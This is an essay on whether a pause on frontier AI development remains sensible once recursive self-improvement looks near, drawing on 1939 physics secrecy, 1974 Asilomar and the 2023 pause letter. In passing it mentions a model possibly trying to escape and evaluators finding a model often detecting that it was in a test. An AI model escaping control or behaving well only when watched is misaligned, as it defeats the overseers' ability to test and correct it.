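# Whether a pause on frontier AI development is still a sensible request once the next step is obvious

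## The request, and the argument that it comes too late

Frontier AI models are the most capable at a given time, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A pause on frontier development means stopping a specified part of that work, either for a fixed time or until a specified condition is met. Requests for a pause go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month stop. People who request a pause worry about losing control of AI systems, the use of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and economic upheaval.

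By late 2026, the dispute is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but also reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Many people now expect this step but disagree about what it means for a pause. Some argue that asking developers to pause makes sense while the destination is distant and unclear but not once the next step is obvious, and others argue nearly the reverse.

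### What there is to stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a frontier model. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The next stage, pretraining, is the first and usually largest part of the training run (the computation that produces the model). The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In later training, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. They then build software around the model, use it themselves, and usually release it to customers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

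A pause could apply at any of these points, but pausing only one would let work at the others continue. Pretraining is the obvious target because it needs so many chips. But since January 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, so stopping only pretraining would let much of the progress continue. Later training is harder to detect because it can be cheap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune one model on a stronger model's outputs.

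A ban on release would keep a new model from the public but let its developer use it in-house, where it would help design the next one. A rule on internal use would address this directly. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. Limits on chip purchases act more slowly, since companies keep the chips they already own. Their advantage is that only a handful of firms produce advanced chips and, as TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* points out, the most advanced ones depend on a machine from a single Dutch company, ASML.

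Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that people could keep using ChatGPT or Claude as they do now if the companies stopped building anything stronger. The AI Futures Project would enforce a full pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. The group warns that even then, companies might generate training data beforehand and save it for when the pause ends.

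A halt, unlike a pause, has no planned end date. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues for a halt because it objects to the project of replacing human labour on any schedule. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said explicitly that training would continue, with companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming that they had. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

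People often confuse requests to slow AI development now with requests to prepare for slowing it later. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools for slowing development at some later date. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Zvi complains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents began by ignoring the difference. The pause itself may be unilateral, with one developer or country stopping alone, or coordinated, with several stopping under an agreement.

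### The argument in four premises

Some objections apply to a pause at any date. Zvi lists three: that coordination is too hard, that the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, and that AI will never be powerful enough to need a pause. The argument that the request comes too late is different because it depends on when the request is made.

1. A pause buys time to learn where development is going.
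2. When the next step is obvious, people already know where development is going.
3. Several developers can take the step, so abstaining changes who takes it and not whether anyone does.
4. By that time the cost of abstaining is large and certain.

A developer who pauses at that stage therefore pays a large and certain price, learns nothing it needed to learn, and prevents nothing.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. The version here combines claims made by different people, some of whom want a slowdown. The closest to a full statement is Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argues that the formula for powerful AI is simple, that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every democratic country stopped, authoritarian ones would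 keep going. This covers the third premise and part of the fourth, but not the idea that a pause has lost its purpose because the destination is known. Eight months later, Amodei was asking for pacing.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state the third premise most bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. Writing for the automation company Mechanize, they argue that AI that fully replaces workers will come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten its arrival or wait for others to build it. The Cosmos Institute, in a critical reply, summarized this as advice to join whoever you can't beat. Rodriguez gives the best account of the fourth premise and uses it to argue for rules that bind every company at once.

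### What "obvious" has to mean

A step can be obvious because many people foresee it, because developers know the method, or because it is months away. It can become obvious in one of these senses years before it does in another. In 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Physicists had foreseen the weapon for years, but nobody yet knew how to make it. The advisers' chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, later testified that their opposition was based on what was then known and could not be permanent (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*). Edward Teller and Stanisław Ulam devised a workable design in January 1951, and the United States tested it in 1952. Oppenheimer said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it.

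That is an example of the argument that the request comes too late. Its weakness is that whether anyone ought to build the bomb was still an open question after the new design had settled that it would work.

The second premise has the same problem. It needs the step to be obvious only in the weakest sense, that many people foresee it, but people can foresee a step without knowing what it will do. Anthropic is as well placed as anyone to foresee self-improving AI, yet it says that how the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) turns out in that future is among the things it is least certain about. The possible outcomes range from models finding new solutions themselves to small faults compounding from one generation to the next until people lose control.

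A developer could know exactly where AI development is heading and still need time for other work, although the first premise assumes that finding out is the only use for the time. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, listed things to do with slower development, and Zvi reproduces the list. It includes much better interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), independent auditors with plenty of practice, stronger means of controlling models that misbehave, and preparation against biological threats.

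The third premise requires several developers to know the method, not just foresee the step, and the evidence for it is respectable. Barnett and colleagues point to simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminium process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886, and the telephone filings that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray made on the same day. They add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the time open models take to match the first closed model of the era has halved with each generation.

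This evidence supports a weaker claim than the premise. Hall and Héroult were not trying to hold back, so their case shows what happens when nobody abstains. Barnett and colleagues grant that restrictions can delay a technology, and most people who request a pause want only a delay. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) go further and treat prominent debates about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change.

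Another problem with the four-month figure is that it measures how quickly followers repeat a leading lab's advance, so it is probably a poor guide to how quickly they would make the advance first. SemiAnalysis describes followers identifying an advance, reverse-engineering it and replicating it, with help from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If the leader never takes the step, the followers have nothing to copy. The AI Futures Project argues on these grounds that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well.

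One lab's decision to stop may also influence others. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, denies that frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that each stop makes the next one easier. Zvi did not agree in August 2026 but was "a lot less confident" than two weeks before. The writer Scott Alexander took the opposing view in November. Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarises his position as being that urging companies to stop alone spoils the chances of a good outcome if the race goes on anyway. Anthropic's position is closer to Alexander's. It says a pause by one lab would change who leads and accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

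Only the fourth premise requires the step to be months away. In Rodriguez's example, if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. But if a competitor's AI could already do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies working around the clock might get through several months' worth of research in that month, and the gap would keep growing. Waiting therefore makes a pause likely to set a company back further, but not certain to, since Rodriguez concedes that nobody knows what happens once AI takes over the research. A company also falls behind only if others carry on. A coordinated pause would only delay whatever good the next models would have done. This may be the reason for something the writer Ruxandra Teslo says in a remark quoted in Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them.

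### The opposite argument

The opposite view is that a pause gives researchers something relevant to study only if it comes late, when models are capable and sometimes misbehave. Earlier models cannot yet do the things that worry people.

Amodei, who thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, now reasons this way. So does Mo Bavarian of OpenAI, who says in a statement reprinted by Zvi that alignment work once seemed premature because there was a high chance that it would be useless for the eventual systems. Anyone who accepted both the argument that a pause is too early and the argument that it is too late would have to conclude that there is never a right time to pause. But the two arguments conflict. The second assumes that people have nothing left to learn once the next step is obvious, which is false if the most informative models appear only shortly before the dangerous step.

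### Four conditions for a useful pause

A useful pause has to start before the dangerous step, so its timing depends on which step is dangerous. Rodriguez observes that rules triggered by a dangerous ability usually take effect when a model is already close to having it. By then someone could steal the model, or it might try to escape. If the model is dangerous as soon as it exists, the pause must begin before the training run. A pause between training and internal use could still be in time if the danger comes from using the model to build the next one.

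The pause must also bind everyone able to take that step. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) regards this as hopeless because a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry, each would have a strong incentive to defect, and nobody could enforce the agreement against a large state. That overstates the requirement, since most firms could not build a frontier model, but binding those that could is still hard. Anthropic, which wants the option of a pause, says that well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, although training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. As methods spread, more parties become able to take the step, so a longer pause has to bind more of them.

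The length of a pause should depend on the specific work to be done during it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recorded in October 2023 one complaint about the six-month proposal, that companies needed longer than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. The essay *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023, estimated that adequate information security could take years, and gave no date for the necessary breakthroughs in alignment. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. These periods differ widely, and without knowing what work a pause is for, nobody can choose between them.

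Finally, a pause needs a rule for ending. Without one, it either becomes an indefinite halt that nobody agreed to or lasts only until the first party loses patience. Anthropic wants any agreement to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A fixed end date is the easiest rule to write, but the date may come before the work is finished, and unused chips and methods may have built up by then. A safety test fits the purpose better if people can trust it, but at present they have reason not to. Rodriguez reports that evaluators found OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and good behaviour proves little when a model has detected the test.

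## Two earlier requests to hold back an obvious next experiment, 1939 and 1974

In 1939 a few nuclear physicists asked their colleagues not to publish one kind of measurement. In 1974 eleven biologists asked theirs to put off two kinds of experiment. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had not tried to police themselves this way in the years between. In both cases, specialists could see the next experiment coming. The physicists' request failed within weeks, after a group in Paris replied that it was reasonable but came too late. The biologists' request held for seven months.

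### Why the number of neutrons mattered

By January 1939 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy, a process called fission. To produce useful power or an explosion, each fission has to cause at least one more, which can happen only if the splitting nucleus releases neutrons. Suppose it releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them split another nucleus while the rest escape or are absorbed by other atoms. Each generation then has ν × p times as many fissions as the one before. If that product stays below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Some neutrons are always lost, so a value of ν near 1 would have ruled out a chain reaction. To keep the reaction going, half the neutrons must split another nucleus if ν is 2, but fewer than a third if ν is 3.5.

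Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard predicted that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

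In January 1939 Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

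### "Too late"

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to try the same experiments. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons, though not yet how many.

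The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors send papers to journals as usual, to protect their claim to have been first, but that editors delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to it although he doubted that anyone could keep such results secret.

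Joliot and his colleagues cabled back on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's detection of neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington neutrons emerged seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway. On 22 April, *Nature* published his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

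The decisive number was therefore still unpublished when Joliot's group said the request came too late, and the group then published it. But the news report was only one of their reasons. Weart lists others, including Joliot's belief in open science, the fear that rivals would publish first, and the need for a success that would attract money for industrial nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Joliot told Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that an effective agreement had to include every laboratory capable of the work. He was right about that, but his group wrongly believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the question, when only Columbia had been doing a similar experiment.

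The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Secrecy would probably have only delayed these programmes, since German physicists could have measured the number themselves, but with war approaching, a delay was all Szilard wanted.

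### Secrecy from 1940

Szilard did not think he had lost everything. In July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense". He was right, because people who knew that a chain reaction was possible were still a long way from knowing how to build a reactor, and further from knowing how to build a bomb.

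One open question was what to use as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor without absorbing them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the Germans would have needed much more than the right moderator to make a bomb.

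Journals were the remaining gap. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making the element later named plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and publish them eventually, with their original dates and a note thanking the authors. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists could publish on fission, without any government involvement. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now essentially on a war basis.

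Breit's committee restricted what physicists could read but left them free to do the research. Szilard himself sought government support for reactor work throughout this period. The episode is therefore a better precedent for AI companies keeping their methods from rivals than for a pause in development.

### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

The biologists did stop experiments. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes by inserting them into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971 and told the class that her laboratory was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Her teacher, Robert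 Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population, and he contacted Berg to insist that he stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of the pause. In 1972 Mertz helped discover a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. She used it to make the hybrid molecules, then destroyed them without putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used her method to copy bacterial genes in March 1973. By October they had copied frog genes with the help of another of Berg's students. Yi concludes that Berg inadvertently gave them the opportunity by pausing.

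This roughly fits the premise that abstaining changes only who takes a step. Cohen and Boyer cloned genes first, but they used DNA that did not come from a tumour virus, so they did not repeat the experiment that had alarmed Pollack. Their work involved antibiotic-resistance genes, which worried people for other reasons. After Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973, participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

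### Seven months

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that were new to them. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining DNA from animals to bacterial DNA. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that waiting would delay worthwhile science.

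The deferral would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The authors also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. That is hard to verify because the moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors. Some Europeans suspected a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague accuse the Americans of creating a "closed shop", in which they would probably pursue their own early results while a moratorium kept others out. Britain nevertheless set up its own expert committee the day after the letter appeared, and Berg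 recruited the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner to help organise the meeting.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, almost a third from outside the United States. David Baltimore opened by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. This probably made agreement easier, but it also left out people who wanted to discuss who should control the technology. Yi notes that the organisers considered inviting one such critic, the biologist Ethan Signer, but did not. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict rules.

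Those rules matched the precautions to the supposed danger of each experiment. Four levels of physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Three levels of biological containment depended on the bacteria used. At the middle level, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, they also had to check its safety by feeding it to animals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the agency's director did not wait for the environmental impact statement, because he thought it more urgent to let research proceed.

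The moratorium ended because scientists had agreed, in seven months, on ways to limit the spread of the molecules. The letter allowed this, although they had not yet measured the hazards. European biologists were still discussing the protocol for a risk-testing experiment in September 1976. Experience later suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. A high-containment laboratory that the Europeans had built in Heidelberg soon became obsolete. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, still described the risks as hypothetical. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster, since there may have been none to prevent, but much better evidence that scientists can stop, agree on rules and start again even when the next step is obvious. Mertz had seen in 1971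 where the work was going, and researchers still had to work out containment in 1974.

### Why the biologists stopped and the physicists did not

The biologists succeeded even though they had more laboratories to persuade, so the number of actors cannot be the whole explanation. Who made the request also mattered. Weart thinks the French would have found the 1939 plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The National Academy backed the 1974 letter, and Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose, signed it. The NIH also paid for most of the American research and could withhold its money. Frontier AI has few developers, as fission research did in 1939, but they raise their own money, so no single funder could hold them all to a pause.

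The war made it easier for physicists to withhold their results in 1940, because keeping them from Germany hurt only the enemy. A country that paused AI development alone would hold back its own work and might help a rival. The biologists had no enemy, and the suspicious Europeans feared, at worst, falling behind in science. Neither case shows how governments would behave if they thought a pause might weaken their military position.

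Commercial interest was a smaller obstacle to a pause in 1974 than it soon became. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's work in November 1974, during the moratorium, but few people at Asilomar knew. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and a race to produce human insulin followed. In early 1977, San Francisco researchers working on the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and they carried on for weeks after learning of the breach. Genentech legally avoided the NIH guidelines by building its insulin gene from synthetic DNA. The guidelines applied only to NIH-supported research in any case, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A pause in AI would have to begin with the commercial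 race already under way.

The biologists could also say exactly what they wanted stopped. A laboratory could tell from its own plans whether an experiment was on the list, and could switch to a safer one. AI developers would find this harder, because one training run can make a model better at both writing ordinary software and doing AI research.

The two requests also had very different terms for ending. In his cable, Weisskopf proposed delaying publication until there were certain to be no harmful consequences, a condition that physicists could hardly ever have met, and he named nobody to decide whether they had met it. The biologists' condition was also vague, but they had called a meeting for early 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again.

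The biologists could also remove much of the danger without giving up the experiment, by using weakened bacteria that would copy a gene for research but die outside the laboratory. Developers of AI that builds its own successor have no such solution, because the ability that people fear is the one the developers are trying to create.

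## The six-month letter of 2023 and the case that a delay would backfire

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model of its time, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute was asking companies to hold back their main product, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked colleagues to put off experiments that had no commercial use yet. The companies carried on, and that autumn several researchers argued that a pause would have made matters worse.

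### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors. It said governments should impose the pause if companies did not agree to one quickly, and that companies could keep refining their existing systems. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day the letter became public. It also gave no measure of a model's power, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so a company could have disputed whether the pause covered its next model.

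During the six months, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors were to check that developers followed them. Developers would also help governments create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and pay for safety research. Six months was very little time for all this, since the guidelines for recombinant DNA, a much narrower subject, had taken nearly two years. The institute also did not name anyone to write the protocols.

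It was also unclear when the pause would end. The signatories asked for "at least 6 months" and for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not say whether the pause would last until the protocols achieved this. In a footnote they cited a weaker standard, under which a system must not pose an unreasonable safety risk.

More than 1,100 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total passed 30,000 by September. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed. The institute evidently had earlier scientists in mind. Akhil (2023) announced the letter in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* alongside an item on Szilard's 1945 petition to restrain the use of the atomic bomb.

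### What developers did in those six months

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at an MIT event in April. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of it and said that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but he thought the signatories had missed most of the technical detail about where developers needed to pause. An earlier draft of the letter claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said that OpenAI was not training it and would not do so for some time, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. OpenAI still had not started in June, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023).

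For at least part of the six months, then, OpenAI was not training the model that the signatories most wanted to stop, and it had not changed its plans. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. This was a fair criticism, because a limit on new models does little about what a company builds with the model it has.

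Google did have a new model in training. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was not ready to commit to a pause. In May, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was still in training and already showed abilities that no earlier model had. When Google unveiled Gemini in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had used. By its own account, Google had spent part of the six months training the kind of model the signatories had asked it not to train.

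New competitors also entered. According to a July report in Fortune (2023), Musk had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter, and had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it. In September, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) concluded that the pause had been "more like a firing gun", though it gives no evidence that the letter caused any of this investment.

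Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) in September that the organisers had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" that had trapped executives. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. The letter did well by that measure, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, as the White House collected voluntary safety commitments from companies and Britain prepared a summit on frontier AI. Another signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, was less satisfied because no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to revealing its training data. Reid Hoffman,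 a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the signatories had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

### The objection that six months was too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but thought the signatories were "asking for too little" to solve the problem. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take at least half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because nobody would survive a failure.

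He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and limit the computing power allowed for any training run, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he said, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

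Whether the plan is reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Under *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted that the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of disaster, but called it insane for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Another reader mentioned Israel's air strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, which had not led to war. A third replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so neither was a guide to what would follow an attack on China.

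Yudkowsky's point about the length of the pause does not depend on his estimate of the danger. If the work takes years, a six-month pause ends with most of it undone. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, had a similar worry. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she feared laboratories would go straight back to building powerful models after six months, and that people would decide the pause had been for show. She preferred a lasting commitment to let outsiders test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities.

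### The next model and the destination

In 2023 the next model was fairly obvious. Developers had improved on each GPT model largely by training the next with more computing power, and few people doubted that someone would train a model stronger than GPT-4. The letter's drafters thought GPT-5 was already under way.

The next step in AI development was less obvious in 2023 than it looked. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that in April Altman expected the era of "giant, giant models" to end and developers to improve models in other ways. He was partly right. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and by then the industry relied less on larger pretraining runs. The letter's signatories had worried about "ever-larger" models, so a pause spent preparing for those would have missed part of what came next.

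It was not obvious where AI development was leading. Piper reported that many people building these systems expected a world-changing one within three to five years. She thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong, but was not sure. People who considered AI dangerous disagreed about whether such a system would arrive within a few years or a few decades, and whether GPT-4's good behaviour was any evidence of how its successors would behave.

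If a pause makes sense only while it is unclear where AI development is heading, then 2023 was a good time for one. The request failed anyway, and Altman and Pichai did not say it came too late. The signatories had no way to check or enforce compliance, and each company had rivals who might carry on.

Piper did think the request might have come too early. In her view, the most important time to pause was just before building a model that could make humans obsolete, and a pause in 2023 was useful mainly as a step towards recognising that moment. She also worried that the request would affect companies unequally. OpenAI was perhaps the only one able to train a model beyond GPT-4 within six months, though Google's progress with Gemini makes that doubtful. If OpenAI alone had to wait, the others could catch up, and OpenAI might then attempt an even larger jump to get ahead again. It would also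 have lost some of the lead it might have needed for a longer pause when its models became dangerous.

### Overhang

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that capabilities would jump suddenly after a pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, but companies could not use them for larger training runs until it ended, and then they would use all the improvement at once. This unused stock of chips and methods is called the overhang.

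The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the pause stops. Effective compute is roughly the number of chips available for a training run, times their speed, times the efficiency of the training methods. If chips improve by a factor *c* each year and methods by a factor *m*, effective compute grows by a factor of (*c* × *m*)<sup>*T*</sup> over *T* years. Suppose a pause lasts two years and both improve threefold a year, a rate chosen only to keep the sums simple.

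| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Growth in methods | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models only | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Training and chip growth | none | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Training, chip growth and research on methods | none | none | none |

Effective compute would also have grown 81-fold in two years without a pause, so the harm comes from skipping intermediate models, not from reaching a higher level of compute. A company training a new model every six months would have used three times as much effective compute for each model as for the last, giving researchers three intermediate models to study before the one with 81 times the starting compute. After the pause, the company could train that model without training the other three first.

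Regulators could prevent this by lifting the limit gradually. If they let effective compute rise ninefold every six months after the pause, companies would catch up with the growth in chips and methods after two more years, and researchers would see several models on the way. Each step would still be larger than the threefold steps of uninterrupted development. Belrose doubted that governments would lift the limit so carefully. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay on the inevitability of automation, had raised a similar worry that spring. A government might suddenly lift the limit because of a war, for example.

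The main reply is that a pause would also slow the growth in chips and methods. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, points out that AI companies create much of the demand for improvements in both. If they could not train larger models, they would probably buy fewer chips, chipmakers would then invest less in factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. If this cut yearly growth to twofold for chips and one-and-a-half-fold for methods, a two-year pause would lead to a 9-fold jump instead of an 81-fold one, even without any rule against making chips.

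The essay also argues that companies probably could not use the whole stock immediately. They would have to assemble hardware and engineers and then get much larger training runs to work, and some of these tasks can't start until others are done. A pause does harm on balance only if the catch-up is so fast that researchers lose more time with strong models than the pause gave them.

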